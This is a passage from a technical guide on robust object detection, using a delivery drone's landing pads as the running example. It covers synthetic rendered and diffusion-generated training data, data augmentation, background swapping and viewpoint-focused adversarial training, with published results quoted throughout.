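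Testers should also check whether a marked object affects detection of unmarked objects nearby. On a building site, the tester can photograph a worker in ordinary clothes alone, then next to a colleague in a patched jacket, then next to the same colleague in a plain one. The detector fails if it finds the patched worker but misses the other, or draws one box around both. Si and colleagues also ran software tests with patches on only some of the objects and still found an overall benefit. But an overall score can hide this kind of failure, because gains on marked objects may outweigh losses on unmarked ones, so the tester should score the unmarked worker separately.

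Wear changes the pattern gradually. Sunlight fades some inks faster than others, so the colours shift as well as fade, and a landing pad also collects scuffs and puddles. The tester can leave a marked pad and a plain one outdoors and photograph both from the same positions every month. The design is failing if accuracy falls steadily on the marked pad but stays about the same on the plain one. The owner should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, so that someone replaces the print before it becomes worse than no design.

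People also have to recognise many of these objects. Shua and colleagues ran a user study on their redesigned traffic signs, and a designer can do the same by briefly showing a few dozen volunteers the old and new versions, at the size a driver would see them, and asking what each one means. Slower answers count against a design as well as wrong ones, because a driver who hesitates has less time to brake. The tests of reflective clothing showed that a marking that works for people may not work for a car, so a design needs to be tested on both.

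A model update can undo these results. The patches that Si and colleagues made for one detector didn't work well on another, and a retrained model may differ from the old one in similar ways. Accuracy on the marked object might fall to that on the plain one, or lower, even if the print hasn't changed. The designer can check for this easily by keeping the photographs from the original trial and running the new model on them before it goes into service. The designer needs new photographs only if the camera or its processing has changed, or if the print has aged noticeably since the trial.

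## Training on rendered and generated images of objects

Suppose the delivery firm has to land its drones on pads that its customers already own. It can't repaint the pads, but it trains its own model, so it can control how pads look in the training images. Photographing and labelling thousands of pads from every angle and in all weathers would take months. A renderer can draw them in any conditions and label each image automatically. The main difficulty is the gap between simulation and reality. Rendered images differ from photographs in unintended ways, so a model that does well on rendered images may do badly on photographs.

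### From a 3D model to a trained detector

Most projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. Obtain a 3D model of each object. Manufacturers often have design files, and software can also rebuild a shape from photographs.
2. Choose a range for everything that will vary, such as pose, distance, light, surface material, background and nearby objects.
3. Draw random values from these ranges, place the objects and render the image.
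4. Compute the labels. The renderer knows which object each pixel shows, so it can find the edges of the box from the object's outermost visible pixels.
5. Train the detector, usually starting from a network that has already learned from photographs, and add any labelled photographs of the real objects.
6. Test the detector on other real photographs, including some without the object.

A current example for factory parts comes from Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*. Their program accepts a random pose only if at least six of the eight corners of the object's 3D box are in view and the box doesn't overlap another object. It can then let the objects fall and settle, so that they rest on the table instead of floating above it. It sets the brightness of the lamps as follows:

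E = E_max · u^γ

Here u rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole set of scenes. If γ is 2, half the scenes get less than a quarter of the maximum brightness, whereas only a quarter of them would with even sampling. The team skews the brightness this way because very bright scenes wash out the surface, while real factory cameras adjust their exposure to avoid that.

### Domain randomisation

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on rendered images that were not meant to look realistic. The network had to estimate the position of a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. For each training image, the program randomly changed the lights, the camera, the other objects on the table and the texture of every surface. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks.

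The team hypothesized that if the rendered images varied enough, the real world would look to the network like one more variation. If every rendered roof is the same grey, the network may learn to find the pad by looking for a break in that grey, much as the roadside detector described earlier learned the game engine's one roadside texture. Randomly changing the roof's colour from image to image makes this shortcut fail in training, so the network has to use something that stays constant, such as the pad's shape. The method can't help with differences between rendered and real images that the designers didn't think to vary.

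On 480 webcam photographs, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on rendered images. A robot using the estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. However, the real camera stayed in one place, and the simulated camera moved only a few centimetres around a matching position. The experiment is therefore good evidence about new textures and light, but little evidence about new viewpoints.

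Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Removing other objects from the training scenes raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 training images worked about as well as 10,000.

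In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) applied the method to cars in street scenes. They placed 3D cars at random in front of unrelated photographs, covered them in random textures, lit them with up to 12 lights, and added cones, trees and other distracting shapes floating nearby. They compared these images with Virtual KITTI, a set rendered to resemble the real street photographs in the KITTI collection. The table gives average precision on 500 KITTI photographs. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

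| Detector | Trained on randomised scenes | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | +10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | +6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

Two of the three detectors did better when trained on the randomised scenes than on Virtual KITTI, although the randomised scenes looked nothing like the test photographs. The comparison isn't equal, because there were 100,000 randomised images and only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI. The team also used the test photographs to decide when to stop training, which probably made all the scores a little too high.

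In a separate test with all the variations, Faster R-CNN scored 73.7. Keeping the lighting constant lowered the score to 67.6, and leaving out the random textures on the cars lowered it to 69.0. Removing the distracting shapes lowered it by only 1.1 points. The detectors trained on randomised scenes still had trouble with the hardest cars. Tremblay and colleagues suggest this was because their scenes left out context, such as the way parked cars line up along a street.

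Random textures on the target object suit cars, which come in many colours. They would be a mistake for a pad with a distinctive marking, because they would teach the network to ignore the marking. If all the customers' pads carry a white H, the firm should keep the H in every image and vary only its wear, dirt and exact shade. Mixing random surfaces with an optimised pattern would likewise teach the network to ignore the pattern.

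### Photorealistic rendering

Physically based rendering uses ray tracing to reproduce soft shadows and reflections. *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues, 2019) compared it with drawing objects on top of random photographs, which takes less computation, and used the same object poses in both sets. The team trained Faster R-CNN with two different feature networks and tested it on real photographs of warehouse items on a shelf and of household objects. They measured average precision with a stricter overlap requirement of three quarters.

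| Training images | Shelf items, Inception-ResNet | Shelf items, ResNet-101 | Household objects, Inception-ResNet | Household objects, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on random photographs | 48.0 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Realistic, but without the shelf | 58.7 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Realistic scenes, low quality | 72.9 | 65.1 | 49.8 | 44.6 |
| Realistic scenes, high quality | 71.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 49.9 |

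For the shelf items, the right surroundings mattered more than rendering quality. Moving the objects from an ordinary room to a model of the shelf added 13 points with one network and 17 with the other, while higher rendering quality changed the score by −1 and +3 points. Quality mattered more for the household objects, where it added 5 to 6 points, perhaps because their materials and lighting were more complex. With ResNet-101, realistic images of objects in the wrong room did no better than images of objects on random photographs.

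High-quality images were also slow to render. Each took 12 minutes on a 16-core processor, compared with 15 seconds for a low-quality image and 3 seconds for an object on a photograph. One computer would need 83 days to render 10,000 images at high quality, but less than two days at low quality. Graphics processors have since made this kind of rendering much faster.

The less realistic images in this test had none of the random textures that Tremblay and colleagues used, so the results don't show that realism works better than randomisation. The two can also be combined. For shiny objects, *Training Object Detectors on Synthetic Images Containing Reflecting Materials* (2019) concluded that only combining them had the potential to train robust detectors. *Photo-realistic Neural Domain Randomization* (2022) trained a network to imitate a slow ray tracer and produce realistic images with random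 materials and lights. The paper found that realistic variation in lighting was especially important.

### Light and variety in recent factory tests

Recent work mostly uses this combination. Araya-Martinez and colleagues report average precision of 98.7% on a public set of robotics parts, 97.9% on car parts and 95.1% on their own set of 32 small components, using the more lenient overlap rule. Their own test set has 508 real images with almost 20,000 labelled objects, including rusty and scratched parts in direct sunlight. Four choices consistently helped: letting objects settle under gravity, skewing the brightness towards dim scenes, colouring the lights and varying the materials. How the team varied the images could matter more than their number.

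*The Power of Light* (2026) isolates some of these effects by training the same detector, YOLOv12, on 18 sets of about 4,600 rendered images each, showing eight objects from an assembly line. The test set had 167 labelled photographs from the real factory and 140 photographs without target objects, to check for false alarms. Average precision ranged from 35.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the results for a simulated camera viewing the objects from the side, with lamps overhead.

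| Rendered scene | Dim light | Medium light | Bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects alone | 55.8% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| White floor added, out of the camera's view | 60.9% | 63.8% | 60.2% |
| Complete virtual factory | 60.9% | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The floor changed only the light that reached the objects, and it helped most in dim scenes. The complete factory added both a realistic background and more reflected light, so its gain of up to 15.6 points could have come from either or both. It was also a model of the factory in the test photographs, which may have helped as the shelf did in Hodaň and colleagues' test.

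A second simulated camera pointed down from near the lamps. In bright light, glare turned the surfaces white, and the scores fell to 35.7% for objects alone and 50.0% in the virtual factory. The viewing angle may also explain some of the difference between the cameras, if the side views were more like the test photographs. Still, a firm that renders overhead views of pads in noon sunlight should check that the marking remains visible.

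More realistic backgrounds could also lower scores. For a small truck cabin, the side camera's score in dim light fell from 71.3% with an empty background to 11.3% in the virtual factory, where the part blended into the clutter. With medium light it was 72.5%. An average over all eight objects would have hidden this failure.

### Which objects to show from which angles

A renderer can show every object from every angle, but real photographs usually cover only some of these combinations. The firm might have pictures of a pad from above and of roof hatches from the side, and hope the network will recognise the pad from the side too. The grid below shows four objects at four camera elevations. The cells marked "test" never appear in training, and the letters mark three groups of training cells.

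| Object | 80° | 60° | 40° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing pad | A | B | C | test |
| Roof hatch | B | C | test | A |
| Solar panel | C | test | A | B |
| Skylight | test | A | B | C |

Suppose the firm can use 1,200 training images. It can take 300 from each A cell, 150 from each of the A and B cells, or 100 from each of the 12 training cells. With only the A cells, each object appears at a single angle, so the network could classify every training image correctly from the camera angle alone. It would then misclassify the pad at 20 degrees as a roof hatch. Adding the B cells limits this shortcut to 50% accuracy on the training images, and using all 12 cells limits it to 33%. The network is therefore more likely to learn what the objects look like.

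Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran this experiment with real networks. One of their grids had five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, and another had six kinds of toy vehicle photographed from six sides. They held out one cell in each row and column, then trained networks on more and more of the other cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. As training cells were added, accuracy on the held-out cells rose substantially, while accuracy on new images from the training cells fell somewhat because the network had more combinations to learn with fewer images of each.

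Accuracy on the held-out cells rose as cells were added to the training set, even when the team added the angles most similar to the test angles first and the least similar last. This suggests that the additional cells do more than bring the training angles closer to the test angles.

Madan and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to one object from any angle. They scored each such neuron as √(selectivity × invariance). For example, a neuron with an average activity of 0.8 for the pad and 0.2 for other objects has a selectivity of (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If its activity for the pad varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across angles, its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its score is 0.69. Typical scores rose with the number of training cells, as accuracy did. Accuracy on held-out cells was much higher when separate networks named the object and its angle than when one network did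 both, which matters for a drone that needs both answers.

Adding new combinations of properties to the training set helps more than adding images of the same combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used similar grids for pairs of properties, such as shape and colour. With three values of each property and one training combination per value, increasing the number of images fourfold still left accuracy on new combinations 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is an extreme case, like training on the A cells alone, where nothing in the images separates the two properties. In a broader test, accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets only when training covered at least three quarters of the grid. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version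 of each network.

The same paper proves that two combinations per value can be enough if the network's features are a sum of separate contributions from each value. Suppose the features are (3, 1) for the pad at 80 degrees, (1, 2) for the hatch at 80 degrees and (0, 4) for the hatch at 20 degrees. Moving from 80 to 20 degrees adds (−1, 2), so the pad at 20 degrees should have features of (2, 3), and a classifier could recognise it without having seen that combination. The features of pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 are only partly additive. These models did better than networks trained from scratch, but also improved as they saw more combinations.

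Objects are also much harder to recognise from some new angles than from others. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, such as 50 aeroplanes. The training images showed some aeroplanes from every direction and the rest from a narrow range. Increasing the number of fully shown aeroplanes from 10 to 40 improved recognition of the rest only in new views that looked like a familiar view rotated within the picture. A drone trained on overhead views of a pad should therefore recognise it when arriving from the north instead of the east, but may not on a low approach, where the pad's shape looks different. It is safest to render each pad from every elevation angle the drone will use.

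The same applies to light and materials. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, divided lights, materials and camera heights into five groups each. They held out one group for testing and trained a ResNet-18 on one to four of the others, again keeping the number of images fixed. They used rendered rooms and photographs of toy vehicles, changing the light and materials in the photographs with software.

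| What was new in the test images | Rendered rooms, one training group | Rendered rooms, four groups | Toy photographs, one group | Toy photographs, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Material | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

In these tests, varied training images nearly solved the problem of new lighting and materials, but new viewpoints remained difficult. One kind of variety also couldn't replace another, and in most cases accuracy was at least 10% lower when the training images varied in something other than what changed in the test. For example, rendering landing pads in a hundred kinds of light would do little for a drone that fails at low angles.

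The 2022 study also trained networks only on renderings and tested them on real photographs of rooms. A network with varied training images and a view of the whole room reached 69%, compared with 51% for the best alternative without them. The two networks also differed in design, so the varied images may account for only part of the 18-point difference. The main test excluded blurred and very cluttered photographs.

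### Generating and editing images with diffusion models

A diffusion model can make training images without a 3D scene. It learns by removing noise from pictures. During training, software mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The picture is almost intact when a is close to 1, has half its original contrast when a is 0.25, and is almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The network receives the noisy picture, usually with a written description, and learns to predict the noise. To create a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a description such as "a landing pad on a wet roof at dusk".

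To change only the background of a real photograph, the user marks the pad's pixels with a mask. At each denoising step, the software restores those pixels from the original photograph, with noise added to match that step, and the model generates the rest. The pad stays in place, so its original bounding box still fits. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which can blur fine details, so it is safer to paste the original pad back at the end. The pad keeps its old lighting, which may not match the new scene.

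Changing the lighting is harder because it means changing the pad's own pixels. One method adds enough noise to the image to hide fine detail but keep the layout, and the model then rebuilds the picture using a description of the new lighting. The lighting hardly changes if there is too little noise, but with too much the model may redraw the H as a different shape.

For a new viewpoint, the user can render a depth map, which gives the distance from the new camera position to each point of the pad. The diffusion model then generates a scene that fits these distances. Araya-Martinez and colleagues list depth, edges, masks and text among the possible guides. They point out that a renderer's labels exactly match its 3D scene, which a purely 2D method never builds. If the pad's exact marking matters, the user can render the pad and use the diffusion model only for the surroundings.

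Some evidence suggests that training on generated images helps under distribution shift. *ImageNet-D* (2024) used diffusion models to create pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Adding such pictures to a ResNet-18's training data improved its result on the ImageNet-D test by 19.26%. The test pictures also came from diffusion models, so part of this gain may reflect familiarity with their style. Stronger evidence comes from ObjectNet's real photographs, on which this training set also gave the best result of those the study compared.

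*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) measured robustness to corruptions and small adversarial changes. Among CLIP models trained on equally large sets, those trained on generated images, or on a mix of generated and real images, were more robust than those trained only on real images. Larger generated sets also generally improved robustness. These sets contained up to hundreds of millions of images, far more than a firm would make of its landing pads.

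### Comparing with more real photographs

A fair test of generated images compares them with additional real ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) adapted classifiers to various tasks using either images from the generator Stable Diffusion or relevant photographs from LAION-2B, the generator's training data. The generated images helped with some tasks, but the retrieved photographs always did as well or better. The study attributes this partly to visual flaws and wrong details in the generated images, which newer generators may produce less often.

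This comparison matters most for common objects, because a firm can find thousands of photographs of landing pads online but probably none of a customer's unreleased machine part. For such a part, the firm has to take its own photographs or render the part from its design file.

*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) trained several classifiers on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, on 1.2 million generated images, or on both. Generated images alone gave worse results than real ones, but adding them to the real ones improved every classifier. The test used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new angles or weather.

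Tremblay and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on their rendered images of randomised scenes and then on 6,000 real street photographs. Its average precision reached 98.5, about 2 points higher than with the photographs alone. The photographs contributed more than the rendered images, which gave 78.1 on their own. More rendered images wouldn't have closed that gap, since performance with a pretrained network stopped improving after about 10,000 of them.

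### How failures appear in tests

If a detector relies on a flaw in the rendering, it will usually do much better on new rendered images than on photographs. *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies* (2025) found that high scores on rendered validation images did not reliably predict performance on real ones. A common flaw is a sharp edge where software has pasted an object onto a background. To test whether the detector relies on this edge, the firm can paste roof hatches onto new backgrounds in the same way as the pads. If the detector reports the pasted hatches as pads, but doesn't make this mistake with hatches in ordinary photographs, it is probably relying on the edge.

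Wrong labels tend to cause specific, confident mistakes. Araya-Martinez and colleagues' test set includes large and small versions of the same ball and washer. If the renderer also changed the size of each part at random, a small washer could look exactly like a large one and still be labeled "small". The detector would then confuse the two sizes on real photographs, even if it found every washer. A diffusion model may add a second pad that has no bounding box, which teaches the detector to ignore real pads. The simplest check is to look at a random sample of images. If 10 of 200 have a wrong label, the error rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

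*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that as the variety of the training images fell, accuracy rose on familiar combinations and dropped on new ones. A higher validation score after narrowing the ranges is therefore no reason to keep them narrow. Results for each object and angle, arranged in a grid like the one above, show where the gaps are.

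To find out whether synthetic images are still useful, the firm can train one detector on real photographs alone and another on the same photographs plus the synthetic images. It should repeat this with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 photographs, and test both detectors on the same held-out photographs each time. If the difference between their results disappears as photographs are added, more photographs are a better use of the budget. The firm should check fog and low angles separately before it discards the synthetic images, because 5,000 photographs taken from above in good weather may cover those conditions no better than a smaller set would.

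## Data augmentation, robust training and larger pretraining

The delivery firm can also use data augmentation, which randomly edits the training photographs it already has. This is usually the first thing to try because it needs no new pictures and little extra code. Robust training looks for the most damaging changes instead of random ones, which takes much more computation. The firm can also start from an encoder that someone else trained on billions of images, or leave the model unchanged and adjust each picture before the model receives it. Each method helps with some nuisance factors much more than others.

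### AugMix

Most training programs already flip and crop images at random. Adding the expected corruption, such as blur, seems the obvious next step, but networks tend to memorise the particular corruption and improve little on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, mixed several simple edits instead:

1. Choose one to three edits at random, such as a small rotation, a shift or a cut in the number of colours, and apply them to the photograph one after another.
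2. Do this twice more, starting from the original photograph each time.
3. Average the three edited versions pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
5. Repeat the first four steps to make a second mixed image, and train on the original and both mixed images together.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the original image and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 in three edited versions. Averaging the edited versions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.56. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4 and this average gets 0.6, the final brightness is about 0.66. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of edits often doesn't.

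The loss has two parts:

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂) / 3

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the original and the two mixed images, and KL(p‖M) is the sum of p · ln(p / M) over all classes. The first part is the cross-entropy on the original. The second part is the consistency loss, which rises when the model's predictions for the three images differ. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) gives AugMix's value of λ as 12. With this λ, if a two-class model gives "pad" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the first part is 0.11 and the second is 1.64. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.88 and 0.86, the second part is about 0.02.

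The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. The first column gives the ordinary error rate. The others give the error on corrupted images as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same images. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Clean error | Fog | Brightness | Contrast | Motion blur | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 75 | 65 | 79 | 84 | 80.6 |
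| AugMix | 22.4% | 67 | 58 | 58 | 66 | 68.4 |
| Stylised images | 27.2% | 69 | 65 | 69 | 76 | 73.3 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 25.2% | 63 | 59 | 52 | 63 | 64.9 |

AugMix helped most with contrast and motion blur, and less with fog and brightness. AutoAugment, an older method that searches for a good set of edits, did slightly better on fog (64) and brightness (56), but worse overall. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every edit that resembled a test corruption, including changes to brightness and contrast, to keep the test fair, but a firm that expects dim light has no reason to exclude them.

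Most of the benefit comes from applying varied, random chains of edits, which cut one network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 11.2%. The consistency loss adds the least and makes the network process three images instead of one, so the firm could start without it. For a detector, the simplest option is to drop the shifts and rotations, because averaging shifted copies of a pad leaves no single correct box.

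These scores date from 2019, and current training recipes already include strong random augmentation. The fair comparison today is the firm's existing recipe with and without AugMix.

### Texture and stylised images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50's matched it 22% of the time. This texture bias could matter in bad weather, since rain, snow and noise damage fine surface detail before outlines.

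To make texture less useful, the team repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outlines but replaces the surface detail, so fur no longer predicts "cat". A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose the shape 81% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, against 76.1% with standard training. Training on both sets, then on ordinary photographs alone, raised that accuracy to 76.7%. Using the resulting network in a detector raised average precision from 70.7 to 75.1. Stylised images helped with most corruptions, but the table above shows no gain for brightness.

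Training on stylised images may improve robustness mainly by adding variety to the data, rather than by teaching networks to rely on shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) trained networks on edge maps, which contain outlines and almost no texture. The networks came to prefer shape but did not consistently do better on corrupted images.

Researchers also dispute how much networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting pictures spread the texture over the background too, which gives it an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. After a filter smoothed away fine detail, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept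 only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and edges. By their measurements, though, the filter removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling destroyed most of the shape, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The same experiment shows how much training has improved. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

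Whether standard vision models rely mostly on texture is still an open question. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows some pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, but in which the supposed texture still contains recognisable outlines. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard encoders mostly followed texture on such pictures, and that training with language shifted them towards shape. The firm can run Burgert and colleagues' test on its own detector by smoothing the surface detail in its test photographs and measuring how far accuracy falls.

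A newer way to encourage the use of shape is to change image quality during training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began with blurred, faded, low-contrast images and gradually made them clearer, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. On 1.5 million images, their mildest schedule raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 34% to 70% and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger schedule raised the shape share to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The gradual increase in contrast mattered far more than the gradual removal of blur. Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to corruptions. The method only preprocesses images, so teams that train from scratch can add it easily, but it is less suited to fine-tuning a finished encoder.

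### Swapping backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested a way to make models rely less on the background. They used a coarse grid to mark the object by hand in a few hundred images, then trained a small network to mark it in the rest. Software cut out each object, filled the hole it left and pasted the object onto a random background at a random size, position and rotation.

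One test used pictures of water birds and land birds. In the hardest version, every water bird in the training set was on water and every land bird was on land. Another test used rendered vehicles in four settings, such as city streets and open country. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of object and background.

| Training | Birds | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.4% | 9.5% |
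| Strong general augmentation | 15.9% | 2.1% |
| Background swapping | 92.2% | 87.2% |

The general augmentation blended pairs of images, pasted pieces of one into another and changed the colours. It made the results worse, perhaps because it strengthened the networks' reliance on the background. Adding augmentation can therefore do harm, and the firm should check its effect on each nuisance factor.

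The quality of the filled-in background hardly mattered. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered the bird test score by only about 2 points. Cutting too tightly did much more harm, so the firm should leave a small margin around each pad. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) adapted the idea to encoders trained without labels, using grey, random or swapped backgrounds.

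### Why edited photographs lack new viewpoints

None of these edits can show a solid object from a new side. Suppose two boxes have identical fronts and different backs. Photographs of the two fronts look the same, so no rotation, stretch or recolouring can produce the correct back for both. A generative model can invent a back, but the result is a guess. The visible surfaces are also hard to show correctly from a new viewpoint, because moving the camera shifts near parts more than far ones and uncovers areas that were hidden.

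A flat landing pad is a partial exception because its marked surface has no hidden side. The homography that tag readers use can turn an overhead photograph of the pad into a view from 30 degrees above the roof. The marking will have the right shape, but glare, raised edges and nearby vents will look wrong. Converting a low view into an overhead one works less well because the low view has too few pixels to restore the detail.

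### Adversarial training

Augmentation draws changes at random. Adversarial training searches for the change that hurts the current model most and trains on that:

minimise E[ max L(f_W(x + δ), y) ] over W, with the maximum over all δ in Δ

W is the model's weights, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, as in the attack formula in the first section. For each batch, the software takes several gradient steps to find a damaging δ, then one step to improve the weights on the altered images. The extra steps make training roughly ten times slower.

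The four-pixel classifier shows why accuracy on ordinary images can fall. The attack in the first section lowered the plain pad's score by 1.0 and raised the loss from 0.55 to 1.10. The drop in score equals 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training can reduce it by shrinking the weights. But with smaller weights, the score also depends less on real differences between pads and other objects.

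Hendrycks and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training tripled the error on clean images and barely helped on corrupted ones. It did make predictions steadier across sequences of slightly changing images, where the share of neighbouring frames with different predictions fell from 4.3% to 2.2%.

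Adversarial training can make models worse at recognising objects from new viewpoints. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, with three versions of the CLIP encoder. Under the strictest scoring rule, LLaVA named the object correctly in 20.4% of difficult rendered views with the original encoder, but in only 8.7% and 12.7% with two adversarially trained versions. On ordinary photographs, those two versions were only about 2 points worse than the original. Adversarial training remains a standard defence against deliberate attacks, but the firm should prefer other methods for fog or low camera angles.

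### Searching for the worst camera angles

The same principle works better when the search covers camera positions. An earlier paper from the same group, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, solves this problem:

minimise Σᵢ max { E[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λ · H(pᵢ) } over W, with the maximum over pᵢ

The camera position v has six numbers, three for its location and three for its direction. R(v) is the rendered view of object i, and pᵢ is a probability distribution over positions. The entropy H(pᵢ) is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so the search finds whole regions of bad views instead of a single one. The method works as follows:

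1. Build a neural 3D model of each object from many pictures of it.
2. Search for up to 15 regions of camera positions where the classifier's loss is high.
3. Render views from those regions and train on them together with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Update the regions for one object in each class, then repeat the training.

Similar objects tend to have similar bad views, so half the time the software uses the regions of another object in the same class. The team used 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes and kept a tenth of them for testing.

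| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Random rendered views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Worst rendered views added | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, and searching for bad views worked much better than choosing views at random. But the gains were far smaller on other researchers' test sets. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a set of videos of real objects. Those tests contain fewer extreme views, and the network may also have learned how the rendered images look, which would help only on similar images. A firm should therefore judge this method on real low-angle photographs.

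The same search produced ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 difficult views. Among 40 existing models, those with strong augmentation or ordinary adversarial training did poorly on it, and the best reached only 29.4%. This agrees with the argument above that editing photographs does not prepare a model for new viewpoints.

### Omniview-Tuning for vision-language models

Repeating that search for a large model would take a lot of computing time, since training ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects took around 400 hours on a graphics processor. Omniview-Tuning avoids the rendering search by using a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures, which show almost 95,000 objects from many angles. For each object, it averages the encoder's features over all views, giving more weight to views that resemble others. It then finds the five views furthest from this average and trains the encoder to move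 their features closer to it. Training also keeps CLIP's usual loss, which matches pictures with captions. Most of the original weights stay frozen, and training updates only small added modules.

The table gives average accuracy before and after tuning. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are openly released successors to CLIP. The other shifts include drawings, art and a second set of ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Viewpoint tests | Other shifts | Ordinary images |
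|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small | 42.8% → 52.4% | 52.2% → 49.7% | 74.5% → 71.2% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 53.4% → 62.3% | 56.8% → 57.3% | 81.9% → 81.8% |
| MetaCLIP, large | 62.7% → 64.5% | 59.3% → 57.8% | 83.8% → 83.5% |

The strongest encoder gained the least, and its gain came entirely from tests on rendered views. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V+ rose from 66.4% to 75.4%, but on real photographs of objects in unusual poses it fell from 58.9% to 57.0%. The ImageNet-V+ result is probably too favourable, because the training collection includes the 1,000 synthetic objects from the 2023 study and ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same ones. The method may still help someone with an older or smaller encoder, but it has less to offer a team that can switch to a better one.

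### Larger and more varied pretraining

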